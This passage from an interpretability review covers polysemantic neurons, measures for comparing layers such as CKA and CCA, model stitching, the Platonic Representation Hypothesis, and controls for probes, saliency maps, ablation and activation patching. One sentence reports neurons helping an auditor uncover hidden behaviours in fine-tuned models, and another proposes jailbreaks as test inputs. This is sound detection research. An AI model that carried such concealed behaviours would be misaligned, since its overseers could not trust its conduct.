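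All of this concerns strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range of values. Tigges and colleagues argue that the model depends mostly on these, and removing weak activations has little effect, which supports their argument. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The choice of text matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted to understand networks largely to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The BERT neurons that seemed to mean different things in different datasets are a good reason to take this proposal seriously. A description that stayed accurate on these unusual inputs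 would be far more useful for safety than one shown to be accurate only on ordinary text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study neurons by their outputs rather than their inputs. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the name "John", since the program is John the Ripper. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. So some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a simple effect, though predicting when such a neuron will be active still requires a list of its varied inputs.

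### From neurons to the network

Several researchers objected that readable neurons would solve much less than the excitement suggested. *MIT Technology Review* collected their comments, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. He also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

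Potts and Hilton commented before the companion study came out. The study partly answers the charge that the essay was a hunch, at least for one model, but it does little to answer Hilton's objection. His figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because a neuron's label doesn't describe how the model combines that neuron with hundreds of thousands of others. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

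One difficulty with combinations is that neurons communicate through the residual stream, which may be compressed even if the neurons are not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this pattern in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because every layer writes to it. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, a model with 32 layers has 128 times as many. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. The last argument is that VPD, the method for decomposing weights, found fewer working pieces in MLPs than there were neurons. This result is suggestive, but it comes from a small model, and the number of pieces depends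 partly on the method.

If Linsefors is right, researchers could describe every neuron correctly and still misread the connections between them. In the earlier example of three features in two units, a neuron that reads feature A also receives −0.5 whenever B or C is on, although neither helps it read A. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights. Two components that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which looks like part of a mechanism but does nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson, writing two months before Cammarata, also assumed that each neuron contributes to several features depending on context.

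Recalling a fact is one example of what reading combinations of neurons might involve. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so single neurons didn't usually hold facts. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could follow how the model recalled the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had similarly done worse than ordinary probes. Steering models with neurons required no training and worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

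## How can two layers or two networks be compared?

Researchers who had fully described one network's neurons would have to start again with the next network, unless the two had learned much the same things. Checking this requires a way to compare whole layers.

### Why units do not pair up

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the fifth unit in one network has no special relation to the fifth unit in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and recorded the activations of all units on the same images. They then compared every pairing of units between networks and matched those whose activations were most strongly correlated.

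The four networks were almost equally accurate, but only some of their units matched. In the first layer, correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent variation in human faces where another uses five. Five of the six units could then have good matches, but the sixth would have none. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) applied a stricter test of whether small groups of units in two networks could reproduce each other's activations, and found almost no matches.

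Comparing the distances between inputs avoids this problem. If two networks process the same 1,000 photographs, each layer yields a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of photographs. The tables are the same size however many units the layers have, and each row refers to the same photograph in every table. Reordering or rotating the units does not change the distances.

### Representational similarity analysis

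Neuroscientists had already met this difficulty, because they cannot pair up a monkey's neurons with a person's. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA). The researcher presents a set of stimuli, measures how different the responses to each pair are, and correlates the resulting table of differences with one from another brain or a model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that such a table captures which distinctions a representation emphasises.

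Kriegeskorte's group compared how the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, responds to pictures of animate and inanimate objects in humans and monkeys. As *Representational maps in the brain* describes, the human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from electrodes that recorded single cells. These two kinds of data could be compared only through the tables.

### Canonical correlation

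Early comparisons of artificial networks mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. *SVCCA* (2017) first discards directions with little variance, on the grounds that many of them are mostly noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the layer's activations.

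Stretching a layer's activations along some directions, or applying any other reversible linear change, doesn't change the CCA score. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) considers this an advantage, because layers usually apply a linear change to their input. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. With 1,000 inputs and at least 1,000 independent units, for example, some weighted sum of the units fits any list of 1,000 numbers exactly, so the measure must give every such layer the same score, whatever the layer has learned.

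### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations and overall scale but not stretching in particular directions. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Let Y be the same for the other layer. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

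where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula is equivalent to taking the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer and computing the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs give the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The units are uncorrelated and vary equally, so XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, and ‖XᵀX‖ = √32 ≈ 5.66. A rotated copy of the layer has the same dot products between inputs, so its similarity score with the original is 1.

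If we now delete the second unit, YᵀX is (4, 0), so the numerator is 16, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 4. The score is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The copy has lost half the information and can no longer distinguish the first input from the second, even though the score may look like a fairly close match.

| Copy of the layer | Average CCA correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| rotated | 1 | 1 |
| second unit multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
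| second unit deleted | 1 | 0.71 |

CCA gives a perfect score to the last copy, which is missing a unit, because CCA averages over the units of the smaller layer. CKA gives that copy a lower score, but it gives nearly the same score to a copy with a stretched unit, even though the next layer could undo the stretching and no later layer could restore a deleted unit.

### What the comparisons found

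Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure was reasonably accurate. Earlier studies had reported little similarity between the middle layers of separately trained networks, and these results suggest that this was partly because of the measures used.

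Using CKA, they also found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Networks trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers but less similar later ones.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared networks of different widths and depths. In networks that were large relative to their training data, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations according to CKA. They called this a block structure. Outside the blocks, layers at the same relative depth were similar across wide and deep networks, but the blocks differed even between networks that had only different starting weights.

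One dominant direction in the activations, passed from layer to layer, accounted for most of the similarity within a block. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that direction, the block nearly vanished from the comparison. The layers were not identical, since each still applied a non-linear function to its input. But probes for the correct class improved little from one layer of the block to the next, and deleting some of the layers barely affected accuracy, so the high CKA similarity reflected real redundancy.

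Wide and deep networks with equal overall accuracy also made different mistakes. On ImageNet, their accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes, although the differences were small. Wide networks correctly classified 74.9% of pictures of structures and geological formations, compared with 74.6% for deep networks. Deep networks were more accurate on consumer goods by a similar margin.

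### How the scores mislead

CKA depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. For example, a layer might have one direction with variance 100 and 100 others with variance 1. Deleting all the low-variance directions removes half the total variance, yet the CKA between the original layer and what remains is 0.995. If the high-variance direction is deleted instead, the same amount of variance is lost but the CKA is 0.10.

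Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that this matters in a real network. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance, and trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once a measure rated it larger than the difference between two BERTs with different starting weights. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

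| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive here, but it was also highly sensitive to differences that matter less. Its distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different starting weights was larger than its distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of a single BERT. Ding and colleagues preferred the Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the difference that remains. But on one set of models, no measure predicted differences in performance on unfamiliar data better than chance.

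A few unusual inputs can also dominate CKA. Suppose two layers have one unit each, and the two units' activations are 1 or −1 on 100 inputs and uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. Adding one input that gives both units an activation of 30 raises CKA to 0.81. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which researchers raised or lowered CKA scores at will without changing how a network behaved.

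Scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating features can push it towards zero. For example, if a layer has 100 equal, uncorrelated units, adding more and more copies of one of them lowers the score towards 0.1, even though no information is lost.

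### Joining two networks together

Model stitching, introduced by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small new layer, usually a linear one, and train only that layer. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can evidently use the early layers' representation.

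Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise scenes and kept good performance. They found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching is a better way to study representations than similarity scores. The paper keeps the joining layer simple so that it can align the two representations but not do much of the task itself. In the two-unit example, a linear joining layer could undo the stretching but not restore the deleted unit, a difference that CKA missed.

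However, successful stitching does not show that the two layers are alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one small classifier to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer had found activations that differed from those the second network normally receives but led to similar answers. A late layer has already mostly classified the input, so the joining layer may need to pass on little more than the likely class. Stitching also takes longer than computing a score, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the result can vary between training runs.

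### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If separately trained networks resemble each other, they may be approaching a common endpoint. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things.

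Huh and colleagues mainly compared networks by finding each input's ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and averaging the share of neighbours in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. The researchers also gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Agreement reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, whereas chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten. The researchers left open whether that agreement counts as strong.

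They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the dot product of the representations of a and b becomes

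log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, the pictures would occur together as often as the matching captions, and a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same dot products. But one picture can have many captions, and neither contains everything in the other. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this limit and found that more detailed captions improved agreement.

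Others accept that representations are similar but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge on the world's underlying events, because those events are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. If the same activations occur for cats and for small dogs in poor light, a correlation does not show whether the activations represent only cats or both.

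### Re-measuring convergence in 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. Two layers filled with independent random numbers have an expected CKA of roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of units in each and n the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among those pairs tends to be higher even if the networks have nothing in common.

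To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

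Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much even the shared neighbours show. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they searched among 15 million images and captions, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

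The two findings are compatible. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, and agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the larger collections. Both models place cars near other cars, but they differ in which car is closest. The vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

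Captions rarely mention pose, so some of this disagreement could come from missing information. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet with detailed captions, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by RSA, which is more sensitive to fine differences. The original upward trend also did not continue for recent language models when researchers ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests, though it partly continued on the kinds of language test used in 2024. The evidence now favours a shared coarse organisation over a single representation that all networks are approaching, at least for images and text.

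### Maps of a layer

A similarity score reduces a layer to one number, while a map tries to show how the layer arranges its inputs. The best-known method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It converts the distances between inputs into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves points around on a flat page until the probabilities there match as well as possible. The mismatch it minimises is

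the sum over all pairs of p log(p/q),

where p is a pair's probability in the layer and q its probability on the page. Putting close neighbours far apart makes p/q large and costs a lot. Putting distant inputs fairly close together costs little.

Groups of neighbours on the map are therefore often informative, but the distances between groups may not be. A flat page cannot preserve all of these distances, because at most three points on it can be equally far from one another. If a layer kept 100 classes equally distinct, the map would still have to place some side by side and others at opposite edges. The size of a group is also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts its scale around each input and so tends to draw tight and loose groups at similar sizes. With some settings, t-SNE also produces clumps from random data.

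The same caution applies to UMAP, a related method that Huh and colleagues used to map whole networks, with one point for each vision model. The most capable models formed a tight cluster, but the direct measurements of similarity are better evidence that these models are alike.

Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, add pictures to such a map. They collected activations from InceptionV1 for a million images, arranged them on a page and divided the page into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and used feature visualisation to synthesise an image that matched the average. The atlas gives an overview of the combinations of units that occur in a layer, with fur in one region and buildings in another, for example. However, an average may not correspond to any real input, and cells at opposite edges of an atlas do not necessarily have more different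 activations than cells that are closer together.

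## Is a finding real, and does the network use it?

A named unit, an accurate probe or a tidy map of a layer can mislead in two ways. The same method might have given an equally good result for a network that had learned nothing. Or the layer might contain the information, but the rest of the network does not use it.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. These false alarms arose because the analysis ran so many tests. If researchers test 10,000 locations and accept one false alarm in a thousand tests, they should expect about ten.

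*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar but harder problem. It cites cases where saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that trace a network's mechanisms gave convincing results on networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases, not the harder ones where a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

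The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They would report how much the answer varies with the data and settings, and test it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that training contributed nothing. To test this, they repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same design and random weights, and calculate

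p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat their random counterparts only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already available from the identity of each word and survives random layers. BERT may also have learned something about sentiment, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

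The choice of random network also matters. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The controls kept the trained numbers that represent each token and randomised only the layers after them. Before the first layer, r² was already about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38, and the trained layers ended significantly higher than that. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the token representations. A fully random network would not have separated their contribution from that of the layers. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a different kind of control, which tests what the probe can memorise rather than what the network has learned.

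### Saliency maps from random weights

Explanations of single predictions need the same control. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random.

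Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither a network nor training data. An edge detector will outline a bird in a photo, so a map that outlines the bird does not by itself show that the network relied on the bird.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores almost immediately lost its relation to the original. Because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, black pixels score zero against a black baseline whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape even if the gradients are noise.

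Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Integrated gradients still showed the shapes of the digits, and an analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for explanations of a properly trained network.

How badly a method does depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When a photograph contains only one prominent object, there may be little else for a map to highlight. The original test is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but it is a weaker reason to rank one method above another.

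### Removing a property

If a finding passes these controls, the trained network has learned to encode something, but the network may not use it. Ablating a unit tests whether the output depends on that unit, and steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction. Neither test is well suited to a property such as part of speech, which a layer can encode in many directions at once.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the property itself:

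1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions the probe uses from the activations.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining activations on and measure how much worse the network does at its own task.

Removing any large set of directions can do damage, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions. They worked on BERT's final representations, from which the model identified 94% of words correctly before any removal.

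| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

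The probe detected the start of a phrase much more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not reduce the network's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than the random control did. Accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the final step, which suggests that the drop did come from losing that information.

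The result for grammatical roles is less convincing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses them, but their procedure removed 738 directions from a layer with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%, and by the paper's own rule, equal damage is not evidence that BERT uses the removed information.

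The result for phrases also has limits. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries, as the researchers suggest, and the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find.

### Selective units and important units

If single units matter to a network, one might expect the most selective ones to matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

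(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. They warned that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, might be misleading.

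Removing a unit can badly damage recognition of one class while barely changing overall accuracy, so this result is consistent with the ski-resort experiment, in which removing a few units ruined the network's recognition of one kind of scene. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit for beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels dropped by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Each class was an equal share of the test images, so even getting every image of one class wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

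Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it harms recognition overall, but found that it predicts the harm to the worst-affected class well. With 365 classes, at least one will usually do worse by chance, but the affected classes matched what the units responded to. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls harmed the recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Selective units are therefore important for particular classes, which an average over all classes doesn't show.

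### Backup components

An ablation can also miss a component's contribution because another component compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Fixing only one unit at 0 doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Fixing both at 0 reveals the mistake, as does setting A to 1 when X is 0, which changes the output to 1.

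Language models do something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families. The compensation varied greatly between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of it came from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Ablation can therefore understate a component's normal role, and researchers cannot correct for this with a fixed factor.

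### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by creating an effect that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the unusual activations trigger a response that real inputs never trigger.

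Replacing a unit's activation with its average is not always safer than replacing it with zero. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did considerably more damage in the classifier for small photographs.

Subtler problems arise with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes accordingly, the patched part seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network in which this inference fails. For an input x, the units and output are

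h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

When x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch splits this difference equally between the two units, giving h = (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction had carried the input. In fact, the patch has used variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one.

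Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would reverse this preference when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order. The best direction reduced the preference by 47%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% reverses the average preference.

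*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition of an illusion also rejects explanations that people would find reasonable, and attributes the practical cases to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. The three-unit example is open to dispute because, as Makelov's team acknowledges, one can rotate its hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the GPT-2 case is stronger evidence.

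Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could disable them during an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they searched for directions to patch while the pathways were present. Pathways of the kinds that push single units outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the successful patches. Measuring how far the patched activations were from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases.

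In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units being outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the researchers kept the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So a search readily uses a hidden pathway if there is one, but the unmodified models seem to contain few that are easy to find. The check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

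### Important features can be small

Even when interventions work properly, researchers must choose what to intervene on, and they often start with whatever accounts for most of the variance in a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that variance can be a poor guide to what the network computes.

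In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

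Steering confirmed that the network used both features. Moving the activations along one feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the move was extremely large. A much smaller move was enough for the hard feature, as one would expect if it took up less of the layer.

Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, so the hard feature's variance can be spread over several patterns. Features that were common in the training data, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also tended to take up more variance. The bias is not universal. In one experiment, residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

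These differences also distort comparisons between networks. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared networks using representational similarity analysis. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar even to each other. Some of the convergence between models may therefore reflect the simple features they share. Sparse autoencoders could have a related weakness, since leaving out a feature with little variance adds little to their reconstruction error.

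Intervening on the largest features would confirm that the network uses them, but it would not reveal features the researcher had missed. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the system uses information that no simple probe could read. Homomorphic encryption is also very slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to have more readable representations.

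### An order of tests

Stronger claims need more tests. "This unit responds to beds" needs only the first two tests below, while "the network uses this unit to recognise bedrooms" needs the first five. The sixth is for claims to have found everything the network uses.

1. **Try new inputs.** The description should predict the unit's or direction's activation on other datasets, including when the activation is weak.
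2. **Try random networks.** The trained network should give a clearly better result than networks with random weights. If the claim concerns what later layers add, the controls should keep the trained numbers for each token.
3. **Remove it.** The damage should exceed that from removing random units or directions of the same number and size, and it should appear in the outputs the claim is about. An overall average is not enough.
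4. **Look for backups.** If removal has no effect, remove likely substitutes at the same time before concluding that the network doesn't use the unit or direction.
5. **Change it.** Give it a value from another real input and check that the output changes as predicted while unrelated outputs stay the same. For a direction, repeat this without the part that later layers cannot read.
6. **Look for what is missing.** List the network's behaviours that the known features do not explain, and search for the features behind them even if they account for little of the variance.

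## Which methods connect general and single-case explanation?

Researchers can combine explanations of single predictions into a general account. TCAV does this by counting derivatives over many photographs of zebras. Conversely, researchers can explain one prediction with units or features whose meaning they worked out from many inputs.

### Grouping saliency maps

A person would need a very long time to compare the saliency maps for a whole dataset. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated most of the work. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

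1. Use LRP to compute a saliency map for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones it most resembles, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Show a person the groups that stand out most clearly.

The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Completely separate groups would each produce one eigenvalue of zero, so a sequence such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.4 suggests four groups, with the jump coming after the fourth value.

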